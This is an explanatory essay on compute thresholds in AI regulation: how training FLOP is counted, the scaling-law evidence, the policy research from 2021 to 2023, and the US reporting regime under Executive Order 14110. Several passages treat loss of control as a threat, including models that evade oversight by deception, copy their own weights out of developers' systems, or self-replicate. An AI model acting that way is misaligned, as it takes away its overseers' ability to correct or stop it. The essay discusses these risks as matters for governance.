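# Compute thresholds in AI law: aimed at frontier models, justified mainly by misuse

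## Training compute and the dangers it is used to regulate

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. Developers who use more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence model take on extra duties, typically to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as high. California and New York have since put 10^26 into state law, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

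Thresholds this high cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the American order's list of dangers. A model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. The first two dangers involve people using a model to do harm, and only the last concerns what a model might do against the wishes of the people running it. Officials who defended the thresholds in public talked mostly about harm done by people.

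### Counting operations

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation.

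FLOP, the unit of training compute, is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit in which chip makers advertise speed, because the abbreviations look almost alike. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The Institute for Law & AI article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and the chip's rating is then the car's speed. A developer with slow chips can still cross a legal threshold by using more of them or running them longer. At the A100's full rated speed, 10^25 operations would take one chip about 53,000 weeks, or 53,000 chips one week. The American order used both kinds of quantity, with a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters measured in operations per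 second.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. To make a prediction from a token, it runs forward through the network, and for each parameter it does one multiplication and adds the product to a running sum, which is 2 operations. It then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about 4 operations per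 parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because at each layer the computer needs one set of derivatives for the layer's own parameters and another to pass to the layer before.

This is an approximation, because Kaplan and colleagues left out the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another. Those operations are few when the network is wide compared with the length of the passage. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so they need a different N. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data that estimates compute for many models, counts only the active parameters.

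Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published the inputs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company's Llama Team gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. This puts one of the most capable open models of 2024 at nearly four times the EU threshold but 38 percent of the US one, although both jurisdictions were looking at the same technology in the same years.

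Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lets them multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. At full scale, Meta ran 16,384 chips at about 400 trillion operations per second each, some 41 percent of their rated peak. Together the chips performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, and at that rate 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days without a break.

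*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. Errors of that size hardly matter when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, though they could decide the status of a model close to one of them.

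Deciding which computation to count is harder than deciding how to count it. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then refine it for particular kinds of work in post-training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to keep re-measuring it. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The choice makes little difference for a model like Llama, because Erben and colleagues put its supervised fine-tuning (one part of post-training) at roughly 1 percent of the pre-training total. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model specialised in step-by-step reasoning, they cite an estimate of about 20 percent for post-training.

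### From compute to capability, and from capability to danger

The amount of computation used to train a model belongs in a safety law only if it goes together with what the model can do. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the resources used in training and the resulting model's performance. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models across a very wide range of sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. When model size and data were in good proportion, loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute, which is the difference between the European and American thresholds, multiplies the loss by about 0.89. This 11 percent improvement recurred with each further tenfold increase in compute.

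Models with lower loss have generally been better at concrete tasks, and Meta's paper tests how far this connection holds. Before training the 405-billion-parameter model, the Llama Team trained much smaller ones, each with at most 10^22 FLOP. They used these to fit the relationship between compute and the probability a model gives to correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They then related that probability to the share of questions a model gets right, using their older Llama 2 models as well. The forecast for the large model extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. This is strong evidence for the connection, but it comes from a single developer's training recipe and a single benchmark.

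Other abilities have arrived less smoothly. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right, but all-or-nothing scoring is still the relevant measure for someone worried about whether a model can complete a cyberattack.

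According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and the last depends heavily on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm with it and how well hospitals, networks and governments can withstand an attack. Compute is easy to measure, unlike the danger it stands in for, but Heim and Koessler call it "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve proper testing, and would base the choice of safeguards on the test results.

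Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute. On Heim and Koessler's rough figures, renting the chips for the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, so a university laboratory or a small start-up is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. One drawback is that better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median estimate of a tenfold fall per year, though its authors consider the method quite unreliable.

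### Misuse and loss of control

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP may be dangerous because criminals could use it or because its developer may fail to control it. The compute threshold covers the model in either case, but the two concerns lead to different laws when legislators decide how to regulate models above it.

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model as a tool. Loss of control is harm done by a system that acts against its operators' intent and that they cannot easily correct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. A summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a hypothesized risk in which one or more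 systems operate beyond anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible.

Misuse happens after someone with bad intentions gets access to a model, so a regulator worried about it will look at whether the developer should release the model, and to whom. Customers who use a model through the developer's own servers leave records, and the developer can filter their requests or cut them off. If the developer instead publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can run the model on their own machines, and misuse becomes harder to prevent and trace, as IISD, a sustainable-development institute, notes in its summary of the 2026 report. The regulator will also want evidence that the safeguards still work when people try to get around them. Much of this work can wait until the model is finished, because the public is not exposed to it before then.

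Loss of control can happen before a model is released. Developers use their own models inside the company, for example to write code, and a model that works against its operators could do damage there. To address this risk, a regulator needs to know about training runs while they are under way and what the model is permitted to do internally. Somebody must also have the authority and the technical means to halt the model and make sure that no copy is still running. Rules that apply at the point of sale can miss all of this. For instance, a power to order a model off the market does not affect a copy that only the developer's staff use.

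However, some safeguards against misuse also help prevent loss of control. Guarding a model's weights well makes them harder to steal and makes it harder for the model to copy itself out of the developer's systems. The Commission's guidelines treat both theft and self-copying as serious incidents that developers must report. A test of whether a model can break into networks is informative whether a human or the model would choose the target. So a law passed for fear of misuse may give some protection against loss of control. How much protection it gives depends on whether its duties begin before release and apply inside the company.

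### What the thresholds may have built

An AGI-scale system (from "artificial general intelligence") matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. There is no agreed number of training operations at which a system reaches this level, and experts disagree about how near it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that leading systems matched or beat experts on standard examinations in many fields but still failed at some basic tasks. If one of today's big developers produces an AGI-scale system through a very large training run, a compute threshold will already have put that developer under legal duties. If the system comes from a small run or from clever use of an existing model, the threshold may not apply.

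Legal duties on AI developers achieve little unless a government can act on them. Governing capacity means the staff, expertise, information channels, measuring methods and legal powers that a government can use on AI developers. In the EU, for example, the Commission has had legal powers since 2 August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other parts of governing capacity take longer to acquire. In the 2025 guidelines that list these powers, the Commission conceded that the field of outside model evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent.

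The weaker version of the claim that compute thresholds built capacity to govern AGI-scale systems is that this capacity was a side effect. Legislators worried about bioweapons and hackers created offices, reporting duties and testing methods that would also serve for a system nobody could control. Testing this claim means asking whether these institutions would exist without the thresholds, whether they survive a change of government, and whether they cover training and internal use or only release. Arguing from misuse may have won support that talk of uncontrollable machines would have lost. But drafters tend to write powers to fit the danger they have described, so it may also have produced laws that target the wrong activities.

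The stronger version adds that some supporters wanted this capacity all along, with AGI-scale systems in mind, and argued from misuse without saying so because misuse was more persuasive. How the institutions turned out can't settle whether that is true. It would take evidence of what particular people believed and chose to leave out in public. Silence alone is poor evidence, since someone who talks only about bioweapons may simply be worried about bioweapons. Some advocates were also quite open. Heim and Koessler's executive summary lists models that "pursue misaligned objectives" alongside misuse, and describes giving regulators visibility into large-scale risks as a main function of the thresholds. It is hard to call that aim concealed, although the paper came out in 2024, after the American order, and officials don't always give legislatures the same reasons that researchers publish.

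## Why policy researchers chose compute and argued from misuse, 2021 to 2023

The compute threshold came out of a small body of policy research, mostly written between 2021 and 2023. The researchers worked at universities, at think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and at AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and many wrote together. The dangers they discussed ranged from biased facial recognition to human extinction. When the US Senate took up the subject in 2023, the prospect of a biological attack alarmed senators of both parties.

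### What made compute attractive

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute depends on scarce physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest account of why this matters to governments. It came out more than three months after the American executive order, but the argument was older. In March 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* cited work by Sastry, Heim and colleagues as concurrent with his own.

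Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But two users can't use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed and memory.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a machine announced by Amazon's cloud business, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each system of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the machine's 2,500 systems draw 25.5 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. They also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023.

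Computing power also comes from few companies. One manufacturer makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Most AI developers rent their computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. A government that wanted to know about very large training runs could start with a handful of firms.

Compute also suits regulators who want to act early, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted a definition that developers could use at that point to determine whether the rules applied to a planned model. They added that a company that can pay for a training run above a high threshold can probably also afford to comply.

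These properties support two kinds of policy. A law can use training compute to decide which models carry extra duties, which only requires developers to calculate and report a figure. A government can also control the chips themselves, by tracking who owns them or licensing large clusters, which is easier because chips are physical objects from few suppliers. Control over chips can help enforce a threshold, since anyone who knows the size of a cluster can work out whether it could train a model above that threshold. Satellite pictures may reveal a data centre but not what it is computing, so officials would still depend on reports from the owners. Such monitoring also raises privacy problems.

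### From monitoring to licensing

The earliest proposal, Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), contained no threshold. They argued that governments should measure AI continuously, as they already measured inflation and road traffic. Officials would test products for bias and unreliability, track which fields of research were advancing, and estimate how much compute and money went into notable systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work themselves, partly to acquire staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. They also warned that a new measurement body might fail because it was disconnected from decision-makers, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects.

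A short passage on language models in the paper gives the reasoning behind the later thresholds. It says that the compute used to develop a language model is directly related to how much good or harm the model could do. Governments could learn early who was likely to build highly capable systems by monitoring where large amounts of compute were in use. But the paper did not propose requiring anyone to report their compute use. Officials would estimate it from published papers and would test products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal information.

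Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Clark at Anthropic, so both had professional reasons to think about extreme dangers. But they prioritised problems governments already faced: facial recognition, deepfakes, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalise people. They only briefly mentioned longer-term issues from more capable, general systems.

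Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, proposed a far more intrusive system in March 2023. It was designed to detect violations of rules on large training runs, even by governments with skilled hackers and a motive to cheat. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match each saved copy to a run in the developer's records. They would also check that repeating the recorded training would produce those weights, using digital fingerprints of the files to protect the developer's secrets. Copies from an illegal run would match either no honest record or one that showed the violation. The countries that make the chips would track them so that nobody could hide a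 stock from the inspectors.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If an illegal training run used 5 percent of a company's chips, and each of those chips held evidence of it, an inspector who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. The main weakness was that developers had already bought and were using hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to locate them.

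Shavit listed total training compute as one of several properties that a rule could use. Governments might require reports on large training runs, require advance approval for the riskiest ones, or combine a compute limit with a limit on test performance. His precedent was nuclear inspection, which must deal with centrifuges that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material.

He first warned of misuse. Criminals might soon use code-writing models to find security holes and spread ransomware on an unprecedented scale. He then warned that companies and countries might skimp on testing for fear of falling behind their rivals. He wanted to regulate training partly because people can copy a finished model's weights undetected, and he thought it unacceptable to police everyone's personal computers. Fear of misuse can therefore justify preventing a model from being built, as well as restricting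 its release.

A month later, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) went beyond inspection and suggested requiring one licence to develop frontier models and another to assemble large clusters of advanced chips. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on risks from advanced AI, and was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board. He also suggested export controls on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount $1 billion could buy. His other ideas included independent testing, strict security during training and a way to cut power to large clusters in an emergency.

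Muehlhauser said explicitly that he wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI ends in human extinction or something comparably bad. He did not mention biological weapons. In a footnote he wrote that creating the ability to slow AI progress later, in the most dangerous period, mattered more than slowing it now, and that most of his ideas would help with this. That is close to the view that governments should build capacity early with much more powerful systems in mind, and he published it under his own name. He also warned that none of the ideas were original to him or ready for immediate use, and that he spoke for neither organisation. His post shows only what one well-connected supporter of thresholds wanted.

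Researchers who addressed the government directly asked for less. In 2023, the White House's science office asked for views on national AI priorities. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that developers report training runs above a certain threshold and that companies selling computing power check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts. It also recommended additional review for developers who wanted more compute, under the slogan "more compute, more responsibility".

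In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed a full system of regulation, though not every author endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not suffice for frontier models: a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. In February 2023 Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted the weights on public websites.

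Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to encourage safety standards written with outside experts, require registration and reporting, and make sure developers complied. A supervisory authority might impose fines or other sanctions, or developers might need a licence to release frontier models and possibly to develop them.

An appendix discusses how a law might identify these models. The November 2023 version gives 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, and says a law could exempt everyone below it to spare small and academic developers. This version came out about a week after President Biden's order used the same number, so it can't show whether the order took the figure from the paper. The appendix also describes two weaknesses of a fixed threshold. Better algorithms would make it outdated, so the number might have to fall over time according to a formula. Someone could also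 publish a model trained just below the threshold for others to train further, so minimal rules on open release might be needed at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

The authors disagreed about whether the definition should mention danger. Some preferred to cover any attempt to exceed existing capabilities, for instance by using more compute than any model already deployed. The rules would then have applied without anyone first having to judge a model's dangers. The main text instead defines frontier models by their potential for severe harm, and the authors explain that they wanted any regulation to be clearly connected to public safety.

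Their illustrations of that harm come mostly from biology. Their list of dangerous abilities begins with helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, followed by disinformation, cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They illustrate different levels of risk with four hypothetical AI systems, each described by what it can do in biology. The most dangerous can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture on its own, which would be misuse if a person had directed it to and loss of control if no one had.

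Loss of control has a larger place in their proposed safety standards. Developers would test whether they could control a model as well as whether it had dangerous knowledge. Later standards might require the best available techniques against deceptive models, risk assessments before training, and limits on how much more compute a new model could use than the largest model known to be safe. The standards would also have applied to a developer that had no customers yet, although a legislator who read only the opening examples would think mainly of terrorists and hackers.

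Sastry and colleagues, writing after the order, described a much wider range of options, including an international register of AI chips, physical limits on connecting them, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run. The coauthors differed widely on which of these, if any, would be desirable. The dangers they listed include surveillance, influence operations, biological weapons, and AI that deliberately causes harm because its goals differ from people's. They wrote that mismanaging such risks could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction.

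### What the senators heard

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed ways for an agency to set licensing requirements for AI programs, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train and deploy large language models, including his own. A very high compute threshold would cover the same companies. Several senators at the hearing backed a federal AI agency, including Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

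Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to the same subcommittee on 25 July. He knew the research, and Whittlestone and Clark had thanked him in 2021 for discussions and comments on drafts. He divided the dangers by when they might arrive. Bias was among the short-term dangers, the use of AI to make biological weapons was in the medium term, and threats to humanity as a whole were in the long term.

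The medium-term danger drew the most attention. Anthropic had spent six months studying it with biosecurity experts, The Washington Times (2023) reported, and Amodei said AI tools were already showing early signs of danger. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, from the Center for AI Policy, quotes his prediction that within two to three years AI might "fill in all the missing pieces" for people planning large-scale biological attacks. He called this a grave threat to US national security. Reuters put the same risk in its headline, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

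The Washington Times also reported Amodei's view that humanity faces an existential risk from AI in the long term. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opens with his warning that AI was much closer to overtaking human intelligence than people had expected. He testified alongside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who had written a book on the problem of controlling AI. The senators therefore had the chance to hear about loss of control, but the threat of biological attack made a stronger impression.

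Governments also listed misuse first at the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, two days after the American executive order. In the Bletchley Declaration, countries including the United States and China said that serious risks might come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control, where a system does not follow human intent. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration thus included loss of control, but the fields the governments singled out were ones where people already feared attacks by other people.

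### Why misuse was easier to argue

Amodei told the senators that he emphasised the medium term because it had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Bias was already present but less severe, and existential risk was more severe but further off. Someone who expects biological attacks within three years, and an uncontrollable AI some time after that, can sincerely put the attacks first. Anderljung and colleagues also gave a reason by tying their definition to public safety. That explains why they stressed severe harm in general, but it doesn't explain an emphasis on misuse, because accidents and loss of control threaten public safety too.

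Other likely reasons have to be inferred from the record, because none of these researchers or witnesses gave them for leading with misuse. One is that there was better evidence for misuse. Anderljung and colleagues could cite researchers who had used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Shavit could cite NotPetya, a 2017 computer worm that did an estimated $10 billion of damage without any help from advanced AI. On deception, Anderljung and colleagues could say only that it was unclear whether models would develop in that direction and that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. A witness with a few minutes to persuade a committee would probably choose an example like the drug-discovery result.

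Misuse also fitted existing offices and laws. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly out of concern about weapons, and GovAI's recommendations to the White House included a larger budget for that bureau. Anderljung and colleagues cited the federal statute on dangerous biological agents and toxins as a precedent for telling a regulator how to identify dangerous capabilities. Legislators could imagine extending such arrangements to AI, but it was much less obvious which office would deal with a model that had escaped its developer.

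The third reason is political. Both parties were worried about biological attack, so arguing from misuse could help a bill win votes. This is plausible, but the Senate record supports it only weakly, since senators from both parties had also been drawn to the idea of a federal AI agency in May, ten weeks before Amodei's testimony about biology. Nobody tested whether a campaign based on loss of control would have failed, so the hearings can't show that arguing from misuse was necessary.

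Which danger advocates emphasized could still affect what they asked legislators to do. Center for AI Policy quotes Amodei as saying that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before the public can use them. Such a test might well show that a model would help a terrorist, but it could come too late to govern a developer's internal use of the model. Muehlhauser's development licence and Shavit's advance approval of training runs would have applied earlier.

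## The 10^26 threshold in the United States, October 2023 to May 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after Amodei warned the Senate about biological attacks. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, as well as safety and security, where the compute threshold takes up a few lines. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, not companies, so this one told the Department of Commerce to make AI companies report, using powers that Congress had already granted.

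### The definition and its dangers

The Biden administration wanted reports on what it called "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and are useful in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

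The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

- It substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

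Evasion of human control therefore has the same legal standing as weapons and cyberattacks. A model that could deceive its operators would qualify even if it couldn't help a terrorist. The wording doesn't specify who evades control, though the natural reading is that the model does. The wording is also somewhat narrower than loss of control, since operators might lose control of a system that had deceived nobody, for instance because it acted too fast. But the list only gives examples, so Commerce could have treated other serious risks as covered.

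The order's definition covered models with dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards against their misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This makes equal sense whether the worry is that users will get around the safeguards or thieves will remove them, or that the model itself will behave dangerously.

Other parts of the order focus more on misuse. The opening statement of policy names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. The order also required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. This was a minimum list, and it did not include evasion of human control.

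### The triggers

The definition depends on what a model can do or could easily be made to do, and contains no compute figure. A developer can't establish those capabilities before training the model. The drafters therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set interim triggers.

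| What the trigger covered | Interim level | What the government would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Reports on training plans, model weights and safety tests |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same reports |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, with machines in one data centre linked at over 100 gigabits per second | Reports on the cluster's existence, location and total computing power |
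| Foreign customers of US cloud companies | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the kind described above | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |

The first two triggers counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not stay below them by switching to integer arithmetic.

The cluster trigger measured speed, and a cluster that just met it could reach the general model trigger within weeks. At its theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, the cluster would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. No real training run achieves the peak, and at the 41 percent that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the run would take about 28 days. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 chips of the type Meta used. A company with fewer chips could reach 10^26 by running them for longer. Meta's 16,384 chips would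 have needed about 175 days, so a developer with that many could have crossed the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster.

The interim triggers applied to "any model" above the figures. Read literally, they made reporting depend on whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, not on how dangerous it was. Until Commerce replaced the triggers, compute would substitute for the whole definition, including the part on evading human control.

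### One threshold for biology, another for everything else

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. "Biological sequence data" means records such as the sequence of building blocks in DNA or proteins. A model trained on these records learns their patterns roughly as a language model learns those of written text, and it might be able to design molecules or organisms even if it can't write text. The executive order doesn't explain the lower threshold, but the reason is probably that a specialised model can become dangerous in its own field with far less training than a general model needs.

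The biological threshold of 10^23 operations, unlike the 10^26 threshold, could also have required some academic researchers to report to Commerce. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, which implies that one of 10^23 costs about $70,000, an amount a university laboratory could afford.

Because the biological trigger concerns a single kind of misuse, experts can in principle check whether it is set correctly by testing whether models just above and just below 10^23 operations would help someone design a pathogen. If harmless models keep exceeding the threshold, it should rise. The general trigger is much harder to check because it covers weapons, cyberattacks, deception and whatever else might pose a serious risk, and these abilities may well appear at different amounts of compute. However, it also covers dangers nobody has thought to list, and it is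 more likely to catch a general model that works against its operators than any threshold designed for one type of weapon would be.

Neither threshold fits the risk of biological weapons well. The first danger in the definition involves non-experts, who would probably get the most help from a general assistant that can explain laboratory work in plain language. Such an assistant learns mostly from ordinary text, so the general threshold would apply to it. Llama 3.1 used about 380 times as much compute as the biological threshold but still fell below the general one. The order also didn't define "primarily", so it is unclear which threshold would apply to a model trained half on DNA and half on scientific papers.

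The drafters set no special threshold for cyberattacks. The provision on foreign cloud customers was openly about misuse, since Biden based it on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity and it dealt with models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Yet the interim test for such a model was again 10^26 operations, with the added condition about the cluster. This suggests that the drafters did not derive the figure from evidence about how much compute a model needs to break into networks.

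### Where the number came from

Neither the order nor the later federal documents give a reason for choosing 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues used the same figure about a week later, but that doesn't show who proposed it to the White House or why. The figures are round, and the model and cluster triggers differ by a factor of a million, so they look more like convenient orders of magnitude than the results of a calculation.

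In September 2024 Commerce wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. So for most or all of its first year, the general trigger applied to models that companies were planning or training, and to hardly any that the public could use.

Setting the threshold above existing models had political advantages. No company had to report a product it was already selling, and officials could say they were preparing for the next generation. It also gave Commerce time to learn how to read the reports before there were many of them. But the government could learn about the risks of existing models only by other means, although experts were already worried about some of them. The threshold would have been a strange choice if the drafters were mainly concerned about the models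 criminals could use in 2023. It makes more sense if they were worried about more capable future models, whether they feared misuse or loss of control.

### A duty to report

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. The Act allows the president to require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Congress has specified that these powers can be used for studies of the industrial base, meaning the companies that national defence depends on. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security as well as military production.

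Companies developing a dual-use foundation model, or demonstrating an intent to develop one, would have to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming (tests in which experts deliberately look for dangerous behaviour and ways around safeguards), and what the company had done in response.

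The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of self-replication. The first two abilities could help terrorists, while the last two are relevant to loss of control, because a model that can operate tools and copy itself would be harder to shut down than one that only answers questions.

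A company that had filed its report could continue training and release the model without waiting for a response. The order set no standard that a model had to meet, and its reporting provisions gave officials no power to halt a training run or block a release, even if a test result alarmed them. These requirements were much weaker than the development licences that Muehlhauser had suggested six months earlier, or the advance approval that Shavit had discussed.

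The reporting duty suited loss of control better than a test at the point of sale would have, because it applied while training was still being planned and covered companies even if they had no customers and never meant to release the model. However, the order did not require companies to report how they used their own models internally, for example whether the models wrote code unsupervised or had access to the weights of other models. Commerce could therefore have known about a powerful model without learning what it was allowed to do.

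### What Commerce collected, and what it proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau wrote in September that it had collected the information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, describes the respondents as major AI developers and compute providers.

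Companies filed reports under the order, but outsiders can't easily judge how useful those reports were. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence, and Commerce's public notices don't name the companies or describe what they reported.

The rule Commerce proposed on 11 September 2024 would have made this collection permanent. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the hardware threshold, that it planned within the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce estimated the total burden on all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two or three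 full-time employees.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. This figure combines developers with owners of large clusters, so it doesn't show how many companies were training a model above 10^26 operations. The range starts at zero, which suggests that even the department running the survey knew little for certain about the frontier, or perhaps that it didn't want to disclose much.

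The proposal kept the general threshold but changed some details. It raised the networking speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the standard formula for training compute does. It defined training to include fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. It also moved biological models to a separate survey, so the main rule no longer included the threshold most clearly tied to one form of misuse.

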